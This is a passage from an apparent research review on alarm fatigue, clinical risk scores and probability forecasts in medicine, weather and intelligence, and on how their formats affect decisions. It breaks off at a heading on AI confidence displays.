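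Workload is another possibility, but evidence from three Swedish emergency departments suggests that its immediate effect is small. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 monitor alarms, about one every 30 seconds in the two busier departments. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm within 11 seconds and a low-severity one within 132 seconds. At the measured rates, doubling the number of alarms in a busy department would delay confirmation of high-severity alarms by about one second and of the others by about 25 seconds. But staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, and comparing busy hours with quiet ones can't show the effect of years of exposure.

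Repetition may matter more. In the study of kidney-related drug warnings, prescribers who had received more than 20 warnings overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode 70%. Frequent overriders were also slightly less likely than their colleagues to override appropriately, although the sample was small. This suggests that the difference didn't arise because the prescribers who received more warnings had more patients with kidney disease and knew which warnings were harmless. In that case, frequent overriders should have had better reasons than their colleagues.

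Ignoring most alarms may be reasonable because so few are real. If a bedside check takes five minutes, the 24 to 69 checks needed to find one case of imminent sepsis take between two and six hours. The checks might still be worth doing, because sepsis is deadly and Epic's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted. But a nurse with several other patients might not have time for them.

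A reasonable response would also be selective. The Swedish staff answered urgent alarms twelve times as fast as the others. Most doctors who overrode allergy warnings were also selective, but the prescribers who dismissed kidney warnings mostly were not. Low predictive value explains why clinicians ignore so many alarms, but they also dismiss real dangers, probably because important warnings look just like trivial ones. To separate these causes, researchers would need to change the share of real alarms on a ward while keeping the total number the same.

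### Silencing, filtering and ranking alarms

One way to reduce the number of alarms is to silence some. Wong and colleagues calculated that if each sepsis alert silenced further alerts for that patient for eight hours, staff would see far fewer alerts, but most would still be false.

Tuttle and colleagues found a more serious problem with the same idea. Silencing reduced the program's AUC from 62% to 53%, barely better than chance. The program gives many of its alerts in the first two hours after a patient arrives, and a false alert then can silence the system during the hours when the patient becomes ill. A better rule might let a new alert through if the score rises much further, but neither team tested one.

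Adjusting the cut-off to the patient looks more promising. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which nurses learned to choose alarm limits for individual patients, and both alarm fatigue and false alarms decreased. However, nurses often keep the default settings. The developers of TREWS made a similar change at one hospital after clinicians asked for it. The program there waited for a sign of organ trouble before alerting anyone, which presumably avoids some false alarms but delays the warning.

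The case for ranked alarms rests mainly on the Swedish response times, but Johansson and colleagues had no comparison group with only one level of alarm. It is also unclear whether a quiet notice would work as well as an alert that interrupts the doctor. SCREEN and the kidney studies don't settle this because they compared alerts with silent alerts or no alerts.

### Daily alarms and once-in-a-lifetime ones

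Some of these lessons apply directly to rarer and worse threats. A report that an attack is "20% likely" is as ambiguous as a sepsis score unless it states the period it covers. Silencing a missile warning after a false alarm could hide a real attack soon afterward. A cut-off that works for one satellite or region may be badly wrong for another, and there would be no local record of attacks to use to correct it.

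Clinicians can learn more from their alerts than a missile-warning crew can, because they usually find out within days whether a patient had sepsis. With enough cases, they can learn roughly how often an alert is right. A crew that has seen ten false alarms and no attacks knows that alarms are often false, but has learned nothing about whether the system would detect a real attack. If alarms are rare, the crew also has little chance to get used to them, so fear may be a greater danger than alarm fatigue.

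False alarms also do different harm in medicine and missile warning. A false sepsis alert usually wastes a few minutes and sometimes leads to unnecessary antibiotics, so hospitals can tolerate many of them. Disbelieving a missile warning helps prevent a mistaken strike, but an officer who has stopped believing the alarms may also stop checking the radar. Making the check compulsory would help, but in SCREEN, where staff had to acknowledge every alert, doctors still did not acknowledge alerts for more than a quarter of the patients who triggered one.

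## Do clinicians decide differently when they are shown a probability?

Most of the hospital alerts described so far give verdicts, but researchers have also tested displays that show clinicians the probability itself. In these trials, showing the probability alone sometimes changed treatment but did not improve patients' health. In the trials with better results, clinicians also received advice on what to do at each level of risk, although such advice made little difference in other trials.

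### From a number to an outcome

A probability on a screen can help a patient only if the clinician reads and understands it, and it differs from what they already believed. The difference must also move them across their action threshold, so that they choose a different treatment, and that treatment must work.

Suppose a doctor gives a drug to everyone whose risk of a complication is above 10%. If the doctor already estimates a patient's risk at 20%, being shown 60% would be a surprise but the patient would still get the drug, whereas being shown 5% would change the decision.

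Some of the display's effect is lost at each of the four links, and the losses multiply. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors take in half of the numbers, 40% of those differ from what the doctor believed, a quarter of the ones that differ cross the threshold, and the new treatment prevents a bad outcome in one patient out of five. The display then helps one patient in a hundred (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.01). A useful display could therefore have a benefit too small for a trial with thousands of patients to detect.

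When showing doctors a probability doesn't change their decisions, the remedy depends on the reason. Advice on how to act can help a doctor who doesn't know what to do with the number, but not one who never looked at it.

### Nausea after surgery

The closest comparison of formats comes from two studies in the anesthesiology department of University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes both studies, which tested the same program. It predicts whether a patient will have nausea or vomiting after an operation, which anesthesiologists can prevent by giving drugs called antiemetics in time.

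The program uses a formula that calculates a probability from seven facts about the patient and the operation. The probability is about 77% for a 40-year-old nonsmoking woman who has been sick after surgery before, and who stays in the hospital after an abdominal operation with an inhaled anesthetic. It is about 7% for a 60-year-old male smoker who has a minor operation with an intravenous anesthetic and goes home the same day. The researchers had adapted an older formula to local patients, which corrected its calibration and raised its AUC from 62% to 68%, though discrimination was still modest.

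*Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription* (2014) reports the first study, a randomized trial with 79 anesthesiologists and 12,032 patients. One group of anesthesiologists had a risk-only display, which kept each patient's probability of postoperative nausea on the screen throughout the operation. The other group worked as usual. Anesthesiologists with the display gave about twice as many preventive drugs and matched them more closely to each patient's risk, but their patients had nausea just as often.

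These doctors clearly saw the number and acted on it, so the failure came later. Kappen and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the predictions were not accurate enough, doctors still gave too few drugs to high-risk patients, or the drugs worked less well than expected. They could not separate these causes with their data. In the display group, 38% of patients went home the same day, compared with 27% in the other group. Such patients are less prone to nausea, so this imbalance should have made the display look better in a raw comparison.

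In interviews and a survey, the anesthesiologists said a probability takes considerable effort to use. They usually made this decision by intuition, and many had more urgent concerns during an operation than nausea afterward. They also had to weigh the probability against facts the program left out, such as the painkillers a patient would need or the risk that an antiemetic would disturb the heart's rhythm. Many said a recommendation would make the probability easier to use.

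The second study therefore added advice on preventive treatment, based largely on international guidelines, to the probability on the screen. Doctors gave more preventive drugs than before, especially to high-risk patients, and this time nausea became less common.

This is encouraging evidence for a probability with a recommendation, but the design was weaker. The researchers compared the periods before and after the new display, without random assignment, so anything else that changed in the department could have contributed. Of the 42 senior doctors in the second study, 34 had also taken part in the first and had received its results, which may have encouraged them to prescribe more. Kappen and colleagues reply that treatment and outcomes both improved in line with patients' predicted risk, which a general change in the department would not easily explain. That makes an effect of the display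 plausible, but doctors may instead have learned from the first trial to treat high-risk patients more aggressively.

Neither study tested the advice without the probability. If doctors followed the recommendation without using the probability, a display showing only "give two drugs" might have worked just as well.

### The chance of dying within a year

One trial found that showing clinicians a patient's risk of death had no effect on treatment, although that risk should matter more to a doctor than the risk of nausea. In the REVEAL-HF trial, reported in *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, Ahmad, Desai and colleagues (2022) studied 3,124 patients in the Yale New Haven Health System. Heart failure means the heart can't pump enough blood to meet the body's needs. For half of the patients, chosen at random, an alert in the electronic record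 showed clinicians the probability that the patient would die within a year, with a label such as "low" or "high".

During follow-up, 38.9% of the patients with alerts died or returned to the hospital, compared with 39.3% of those without. The margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. Clinicians also made similar decisions in both groups, prescribing heart-failure drugs, implanting defibrillators and referring patients to palliative care about equally often.

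In Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022), Ahmad said that risk scores need to come with recommendations, because otherwise "clinicians do not know what to do with this information". This fits the Utrecht results, but the REVEAL-HF trial didn't test it, and there are other explanations.

Clinicians may not have taken in the probability they were shown. Ahmad acknowledged in The Hospitalist that many clinicians may pay little or no attention to alerts in the electronic record, which already contains a lot of them.

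Clinicians also seem to have known already which patients were most ill. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) reports that referrals to palliative care rose with the predicted risk of death, and rose equally whether or not doctors had seen the prediction.

The most likely problem, though, is that few risk estimates crossed an action threshold, the level of risk at which treatment should change. Nearly three-quarters of the patients had a low or very low predicted risk. A discussant quoted in another article in The Hospitalist said that most had a kind of heart failure for which no treatment would change because of a risk score. If so, those patients had no action threshold, and recommendations would not have helped, because a program can't give useful risk-based advice if the same treatment is right at every level of risk.

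SUPPORT, a larger trial published in 1995, had already tested whether better prognoses lead to better decisions and found no improvement. It involved 4,804 seriously ill patients at five American teaching hospitals. Doctors in one group received estimates of their patients' chances of surviving up to six months, and a trained nurse talked with these patients and their families about their wishes and passed them on to the doctors. The researchers hoped that fewer patients would spend their last days in intensive care against their wishes. But patients in this group spent just as long in intensive care, on ventilators or in a coma before they died, and their doctors were no quicker to write orders not to resuscitate them.

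SUPPORT tested the probabilities and the nurse together, so it can't show the effect of either alone. The threshold is again a likely weak point, because doctors had no agreed probability of survival below which they should change treatment. That decision also depends on what the patient wants and how the hospital usually treats dying patients.

### When advice is not enough

Three trials of risk scores for heart patients went further and connected each score to treatment. AGRIS, in Australia, and UKGRIS, in England, used GRACE, which estimates the risk of death in patients who have had a heart attack or have unstable angina (chest pain that may precede one). COACH used a different score for Canadian patients who came to an emergency department with acute heart failure.

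| | AGRIS | UKGRIS | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 24 | 42 | 10 |
| Patients | 2,318 | 3,050 | 5,452 |
| What came with the score | Treatment recommendations on a paper form | Guideline recommendations | Rules for admission and discharge, and a rapid follow-up clinic |
| Effect on care | More invasive procedures (92% against 84% of patients) | No clear change in recommended care (77.3% against 75.3%) | Fewer high-risk patients sent home early (19% against 27%) |
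| Effect on outcomes | No difference in deaths or heart attacks after a year | No clear difference in heart problems after a year | Fewer deaths and cardiovascular hospital stays after 30 days (12.1% against 14.5%) |

In *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, Saito, Tateishi and colleagues (2026) conclude from this contrast that a score has to be tied to a specific action. The conclusion is reasonable, but AGRIS and UKGRIS both linked the score to recommended treatments, so they show that a score can fail even when it comes with advice.

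In AGRIS, staff often didn't calculate the score, which was part of the problem. Gullick, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Objective risk assessment vs standard care for acute coronary syndromes*, interviewed 16 staff members at five of the hospitals. Staff were supposed to fill in the scoring form soon after a patient arrived, but across all 12 hospitals assigned to use it, they left it incomplete for 41% of the patients in the study's registry. Emergency departments resisted the extra paperwork. One trainee estimated that completion at his hospital had fallen from about 75% to at most 20% as new groups of junior doctors arrived. To reach their monthly quota, some hospitals had research coordinators complete forms afterward, when the score could no longer influence the first decisions.

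Some clinicians who did use the form learned little from it. A senior nurse said of the score, "I think it's validated what we do." About a third of the patients had a type of heart attack that calls for an urgent procedure whatever the score, so completing the form could not have changed the most important decision about their care.

UKGRIS left out that type of heart attack. *Effectiveness of GRACE risk score in patients admitted to hospital* (Gale, Stocken and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors were already giving most of the recommended drugs. Across both groups, 95% of eligible patients received aspirin and 93% statins, so a score could hardly raise these figures. Of the recommended treatments, coronary angiography (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries) within 24 hours had the most room for improvement. Guidelines recommend it this early for patients with high GRACE scores,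 but only 12.9% of eligible patients had it within that time at the hospitals that used the score, compared with 11.9% at the others.

Here clinicians didn't act even though the number was above the guideline's threshold. Gale and colleagues think that doctors may have doubted whether angiography that early helps, and so may have overridden the prompt. If they were right to doubt it, ignoring the recommendation did no harm. Either way, a guideline's threshold has no effect if the people using the score don't accept it.

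### Why COACH did better

In COACH, emergency department doctors had to decide whether to admit patients or send them home. Doctors often get this decision wrong. Earlier studies had found that they sent some high-risk patients home and admitted some who could safely have left. The score was built into the hospitals' electronic systems, and each risk level had a set plan. Low-risk patients could go home early and attend a clinic soon afterward, while high-risk patients were supposed to stay.

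Lee, Straus and colleagues (2023), in *Trial of an Intervention to Improve Acute Heart Failure Outcomes*, introduced this plan at different hospitals at different times. MDedge's *Acute heart failure risk assessment in ED improves outcomes* reports that, after statistical adjustment, patients treated under the plan had a 12% lower risk of death or a cardiovascular hospital stay within 30 days. The difference was smaller after 20 months, when 54.4% of these patients had died or returned to the hospital for cardiovascular reasons, compared with 56.2% of the others, according to HCPLive.

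COACH can't show how much of this benefit came from the score because hospitals introduced the score and the follow-up clinic together, as the physician Latifi points out in a summary of the trial. Some patients might have done better with quick follow-up even if nobody had calculated their risk. Doctors discharged a smaller share of high-risk patients early, which suggests that the score did influence decisions, but they still sent almost one in five of them home early.

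Two other trials described by Saito and colleagues had good results when a score led directly to an action. In the HEART Pathway trial, 282 people with chest pain received either usual care or an assessment that identified those who could safely leave. With the assessment, 39.7% went home early, compared with 18.4% under usual care, and none of those sent home early had a major heart problem during follow-up. Most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain are not having a heart attack, so many tests and hospital stays were unnecessary and could be avoided.

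The PARTHENOPE trial, which had 2,107 patients, tested using a score to decide how long patients should take two anticlotting drugs after a procedure to open a blocked artery. One group received the drugs for 3, 6 or 24 months depending on their score, and the comparison group received them for the standard 12 months. The score-based plan reduced the combined number of harmful events. Because the score determined the treatment, this result supports the treatment rule but provides little evidence about how doctors respond to probabilities.

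In all three successful trials, a care pathway set out in advance which action to take at each level of risk. Such a pathway works much like a set of verdicts with several cut-offs, even if the clinician can also see the score.

### Changing one's mind about a fictional patient

Trials on real patients can rarely show what a doctor would have done without the probability. For *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians’ decision making in fictional patients* (2024), Duijzer, de Winter and colleagues instead asked 93 clinicians about six invented patients. Each patient had had a blood clot in a vein and taken blood thinners for a few months. The clinicians had to decide whether to stop the drug or continue it indefinitely.

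One group of clinicians decided without help, then saw each patient's calculated risks of clotting and bleeding and decided again. The other group saw the risks from the start. Before seeing the risks, the first group chose to continue the drug indefinitely in 56% of cases, compared with 49% for the second group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But after seeing the risks, the first group changed 35% of its decisions.

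The second figure probably overstates the calculator's influence. One invented patient was an 85-year-old woman with a 22% chance of bleeding within five years if she stayed on the drug. After seeing this number, two-thirds of the clinicians who had already made a decision about her changed it, mostly to a shorter treatment. Yet among clinicians who saw the number from the start, 62% chose indefinite treatment, close to the 66% who chose it without any number. Clinicians who were asked the same question again after seeing new information may have thought they ought to change their answer.

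The calculator had its clearest effects for the two patients with the highest risk of bleeding. Clinicians may have been surprised partly because its definition of bleeding included less serious cases that many of them leave out of their own estimates. A clinician who mistakes a 22% risk of any significant bleeding for a 22% risk of major bleeding may stop a useful drug.

Showing clinicians the same numbers did not make their decisions more consistent. On average, 67% of those with the calculator chose the most popular option for a patient, compared with 76% of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians who agree on a patient's risks can still have different thresholds for stopping treatment.

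### What doctors and nurses ask for

The best format may also depend on the user's job. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed seven doctors and eight nurses at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia. Both hospitals used a program that turned measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure into a score from 0 to 8 or more, to warn staff when a patient was getting worse. Doctors found these scores arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a specific event, such as the patient's breathing failing. Nurses were more interested in how they should respond to each score.

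Blythe and colleagues suggest that this reflects the different tasks of nurses and doctors. Nurses receive the alert and decide whom to call and how quickly, and the hospitals' rules already prescribe much of that response. Doctors then work out what is wrong and choose a treatment, and a probability could influence these decisions more. One experienced nurse thought probabilities would be helpful but said that most clinicians, especially beginners, don't think in those terms.

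Both professions also worried that strict rules could discourage staff from thinking about why a patient was getting worse, or make them reluctant to depart from the program's recommendation when they had good reason. Blythe and colleagues recommend giving each group of users the information that its task requires. Fifteen people's preferences can't establish that this would improve care, and clinicians may like a display that hardly affects their decisions. In the blood-clot study, 68% said that the calculator had contributed to their decisions, although as a group they decided much as their colleagues did without it.

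## Do probability forecasts change choices in weather and intelligence?

Hospital trials rarely show how a probability alone affects decisions, because clinicians may not read it or may have no better treatment to offer. Researchers who study weather decisions avoid both problems with simple games in which players see every forecast, have one decision to make, and earn real money for good choices. In these games, probabilities usually improve decisions. Most of the evidence from intelligence comes from officials answering hypothetical survey questions, but some comes from real forecasts and from two decisions by American presidents.

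### Salting the roads

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), students played a game in which they had to keep a town's roads free of ice. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the game in detail. Each night, a player read a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to spend $1,000 of an imaginary budget on salt. A player who didn't salt lost $6,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was at least 17%. The game lasted 120 nights. Players received one real dollar for every $1,000 they had left beyond what salting every night would have left them.

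Everyone saw the temperature forecast. Some players also saw the chance of a freeze as a percentage, and others as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". A third group saw advice from a computer program, which recommended salt whenever the chance was 17% or more. Forecast errors were about twice as large on half of the nights as on the other half. The table shows how much players lost per night compared with the best possible choices. It uses the true probabilities, so luck doesn't affect the figures.

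| Shown with the temperature | Loss with accurate forecasts | Loss with less accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $140 | $521 |
| Advice | $127 | $459 |
| Percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Frequency | $89 | $320 |

Either kind of number cut the losses by about a third. Players who saw numbers also trusted the forecasts more, rating them 2.6 to 2.8 out of 5, against 2.1 to 2.2 for the other two groups.

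However, these results come from the 150 players who had the accurate forecasts first. The other 134 started with the less accurate ones and did about equally badly with every format, even after the forecasts improved. LeClerc concludes that these players never regained their trust in the forecasts. If so, a warning system that begins with a run of bad forecasts may get little benefit from showing probabilities later.

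The computer's advice was right for the costs in the game, but players typically followed it for only three nights. There was no freeze on about 60% of the nights when it recommended salt. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained to some players how the program calculated its advice, and to others why following it would benefit them in the long run. Neither explanation improved their decisions.

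In a third experiment, combining the advice with a probability lowered the expected cost to between $1,034 and $1,054 per night, compared with $1,121 for players who saw only the temperature. LeClerc considers the combination the best format, but no group in this experiment saw a probability without advice, so that conclusion depends on comparing results from different experiments.

Percentages also had a drawback. When the chance of a freeze was between 17% and 23%, players should have salted, but those who saw a percentage didn't 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. The players who saw percentages still did better overall, because they salted more often on nights when a freeze was more likely than this and wasted less salt on safer ones. People may feel that 20% is too low to act on, even when their own costs justify acting. This could be dangerous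 in a system that relies on easy precautions, such as checking a second sensor when the chance of an attack is far below 1%.

### Sticking with the default and departing from it

Advice did better in another paid game. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds, each with some chance of losing 100 tokens. They could avoid the risk by paying a fee, which was 25 tokens for some players and 75 for others. The chance of a loss averaged 50%, so without a forecast the best default was to always pay the low fee and never the high one. Forecasts showed when to depart from that default. Each format had 30 players at each fee, and the table gives the share of rounds in which players chose correctly.

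| Fee and best choice | No forecast | Probability | Advice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fee, keep to the default | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| Low fee, depart from it | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |
| High fee, keep to the default | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| High fee, depart from it | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |

Advice was somewhat better at keeping players to the default, and probabilities were much better at getting them to depart from it. Showing players both advice and probabilities came close to the better of the two in every case.

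Bolton and Katok attribute the weakness of advice to false alarms. The more often forecasts had turned out wrong, the less willing players were to depart from the default, especially if they saw only advice. An 80% forecast implies that the loss won't happen one time in five, whereas "pay the fee" looks like a mistake whenever the loss doesn't happen. As in the road-salting game, telling players how the advice worked was a poor substitute for showing them the probability.

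### False alarms and the best warning threshold

Forecasters who worry about losing people's trust can also issue fewer warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) modeled this option, assuming that people heed warnings less often when many are false. LeClerc reports that the two suggested raising the probability at which forecasters warn. The simple cost-loss ratio is too low a threshold for such an audience because it assumes that everyone responds to every warning.

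The reasoning is that a warning issued just above the simple threshold gains almost nothing, since the expected benefit barely exceeds the burden of taking precautions. Such a warning is also the most likely to be false, and a false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next warning, which may concern a much more probable storm. Dropping the borderline warnings therefore sacrifices little and makes the remaining ones more effective.

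Suppose that taking shelter causes a loss of 1 and being caught in a storm without it causes a loss of 5, so the simple threshold is 20%. In one year, forecasters track 10 storms with an 80% chance of hitting a town, 20 with a 40% chance and 40 with a 25% chance. The benefit in the table is the storm losses that people avoid, minus the losses from sheltering. The last column assumes that the share of warnings people heed equals the share that are real.

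| Forecasters warn from | Warnings | Share that are real | Benefit if people heed every warning | Benefit if false alarms put people off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70 | 37% | 60 | 22 |
| 40% | 30 | 53% | 50 | 27 |
| 80% | 10 | 80% | 30 | 24 |

People who heed every warning do best if forecasters warn whenever a storm has at least a 25% chance of hitting the town. If false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings, a 40% threshold is better, although forecasters then give no warning of 10 of the 26 storms that hit.

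LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, used the road-salting game to test whether raising the threshold helps. LeClerc's account of the experiment covers 354 players. The penalty was now five times the cost of salt, which made the simple threshold 20%, but the program's threshold for recommending salt was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Between 53% and 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms.

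Decisions improved as the cut-off rose to 30% and got worse at 40%, as expected from Roulston and Smith's model. But the effect was modest. LeClerc's statistics imply that the cut-off explained about 6% of the variation in the quality of players' decisions and 3% of the variation in their trust. A wider range of false-alarm rates might have had a larger effect. Players who saw a probability alongside the advice made better decisions, trusted the forecasts more and followed the advice more often. Showing a probability is an attractive alternative to raising the cut-off, because it doesn't require forecasters to stay silent about real dangers.

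In real storms, people risk their lives instead of a few dollars. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Simmons and Sutter, found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The study adjusted for other differences between tornadoes and places, but it couldn't show directly that the victims had ignored a warning.

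Other field evidence is mixed. LeClerc cites a study of tornado warnings from 2009 to 2011 in which people inside the warned area were no more likely to seek shelter than people outside it. But most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane said they would evacuate again. These warnings were mostly verdicts or instructions, so this evidence can't show whether adding a probability would have saved lives.

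Ripberger and colleagues review research on communicating probabilities in weather forecasts and update their review as new studies appear. In 2022 they concluded that ordinary people can understand and use these probabilities if forecasters present them well. This fits the results of the games, but it does not establish that probabilities make people safer in real storms.

### What "likely" means to different people

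Intelligence agencies have often preferred words to numbers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes a 2015 memo in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency says it "does not condone" using percentages to express likelihood. In a 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies explained that precise numbers would imply "more rigor than we intend".

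People can agree on the wording of a forecast while seriously disagreeing about the odds. In 1951, American intelligence officials warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

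Agencies have tried to solve this problem with official scales, but readers may not interpret the words as the scales define them. One scale for American intelligence estimates has seven terms, from "remote" to "almost certainly". If they divide the range from 0 to 100% equally, as Friedman and colleagues assume, "unlikely" means about 35%. But an earlier review found that people take "unlikely" to mean 16% on average. An official who reads "unlikely" could therefore think the risk is less than half of what the analyst meant.

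### Numbers for readers and numbers for analysts

Friedman and colleagues also tested the fear that numbers would make officials reckless by making guesses seem scientific. They surveyed 407 mid-career officials, most of them American military officers, in groups of 208 and 199. The officials read about invented missions, with the risks expressed either in words or as percentages. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the mission and their support for waiting for more information.

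The group of 199 officials read about a plan to rescue hostages. Average support for the plan was 5.3 among those who saw words and 4.5 among those who saw numbers. Support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. The group of 208 read about a rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help another country's security forces. Numbers reduced their support for the same version of the rescue by 0.9 points but made no significant difference overall. Among 1,458 members of the public who took the longer survey, numbers reduced support by about 0.45 points.

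These results are good evidence that numbers don't make officials reckless, but weaker evidence that numbers make them more careful, because the two versions of the rescue may not have conveyed the same risks. Harm to civilians was "unlikely" in the version with words and had a 35% chance in the version with numbers, about twice what people usually take "unlikely" to mean. The hostages were "likely" to be at the site in the first version, which people read as 69% on average, and had a 65% chance of being there in the second. Both differences made the mission look worse in numbers. Friedman and colleagues leave open why support fell. If these differences are the reason, the experiment is still an argument against words, since some officials supported the mission because they underestimated its dangers.

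In a second experiment, 208 officials estimated probabilities themselves, and answering in numbers made them less accurate. They answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages, and others chose from the seven terms. The researchers scored them by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). A lower score is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

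Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words. Under other scoring methods, the gap ranged from 6% to 17%. The percentage group also gave more extreme answers, on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for the group that used words. Among the more accurate half of the officials, the format made no significant difference.

An AI adviser could estimate the probability itself, so that officials would only have to read it, which is the task where numbers did no clear harm. But an official who adjusts the adviser's 60% to account for other evidence is also estimating a probability, and may become overconfident by doing so.

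### Two minutes of training

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) measured this overconfidence by surveying 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgments about international affairs. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

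The average Brier score was 0.28, and 68% of the officials scored worse than if they had answered "50%" every time. The officials were still better than chance at ranking statements from less to more likely. In the terms used earlier for detectors, they had some discrimination but very poor calibration. Being less certain about every answer would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

Officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whichever possibility they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such pairs of opposite questions, the two average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. A duty officer who asks only "Is this an attack?" may therefore overestimate the chance of one, compared with an officer who also asks what else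 could have caused the signal.

Some randomly chosen officials first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). This is a useful gain for so little effort, but they would still have done better by answering "50%" to every question. Each official took the survey only once, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted.

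Officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. In a smaller part of the study, they used the seven terms, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. The 2017 result that numbers make overconfidence worse is consistent with officials being badly overconfident in both formats.

All of these were quick survey answers. Analysts who write real reports have more time, and Friedman cites three studies of their work. The largest covered 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that they were underconfident. A study of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation found overconfidence at first and improvement over time. The third, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. The survey is therefore a better guide to an official's first reaction in a crisis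 than to a carefully reviewed estimate.

### Conflicting estimates before the bin Laden raid

In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes the debate from journalists' accounts. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance at 95%. Most people said about 80%, the CIA's Michael Morell said 60%, and some estimates were as low as 30% or 40%. Obama complained that he was hearing "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and decided that the odds were about fifty-fifty. He ordered the raid, and American forces found and killed bin Laden there, although a single outcome can't show whose estimate was best.

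Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama's advisers should have combined their estimates before presenting them. If 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the president should act on their average, 69%. They think the lowest figure deserved less weight because it came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence. Obama's 50% gave such low estimates too much influence. But the leader of the search team may have been biased in the other direction after so much work on the search, so the right weights were debatable.

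Averaging makes sense only if the advisers have the same evidence. Morell said that they did, and that they disagreed because of their past experience. He had worked on the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and was wary of circumstantial evidence.

If advisers have different evidence, the combined probability can be higher than any of their estimates. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, two analysts start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. The average of the two estimates is 35%, but if the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 84%.

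Part of the confusion in 2011 was between probability and *analytic confidence*, which is how good a basis the analyst has for the probability. A forecaster may give a candidate a 50% chance because careful polling shows a close race, or because the forecaster knows nothing about the race. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree, and how much the estimate might change with more information.

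The chance to learn more is especially important in deciding when to act. When officials first told Obama about the compound in 2010, he asked them to find other ways to identify the people inside. By spring 2011 they had run out of practical options, and the longer they waited, the more likely the occupants were to leave or notice that someone was watching. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this change was decisive, although the evidence was still circumstantial and the advisers still disagreed.

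By contrast, President George W. Bush decided in 2007 not to strike a nuclear reactor in Syria. Analysts were almost certain that the reactor was part of a weapons program, but they couldn't find the other parts, and Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told Bush that he could report a weapons program only with "low confidence". The reactor was also years away from producing material for a bomb, so waiting carried little risk. The bin Laden and Syrian cases were real decisions, but the accounts of them come from memoirs and interviews, which may leave out other reasons for the presidents' choices.

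Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether disagreement among analysts and the prospect of new information affected the choices of 223 officials at the National War College in Washington. The officials considered invented decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Their support for delay averaged 4.3 out of 7 when analysts agreed with one another and expected to learn little more. It averaged between 5.0 and 5.3 when analysts disagreed, expected that more information could change their estimate, or both. The stated probability also influenced support for the mission, but officials could not have judged from the probability alone whether waiting was worthwhile.

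## Does an AI's stated confidence change human decisions?

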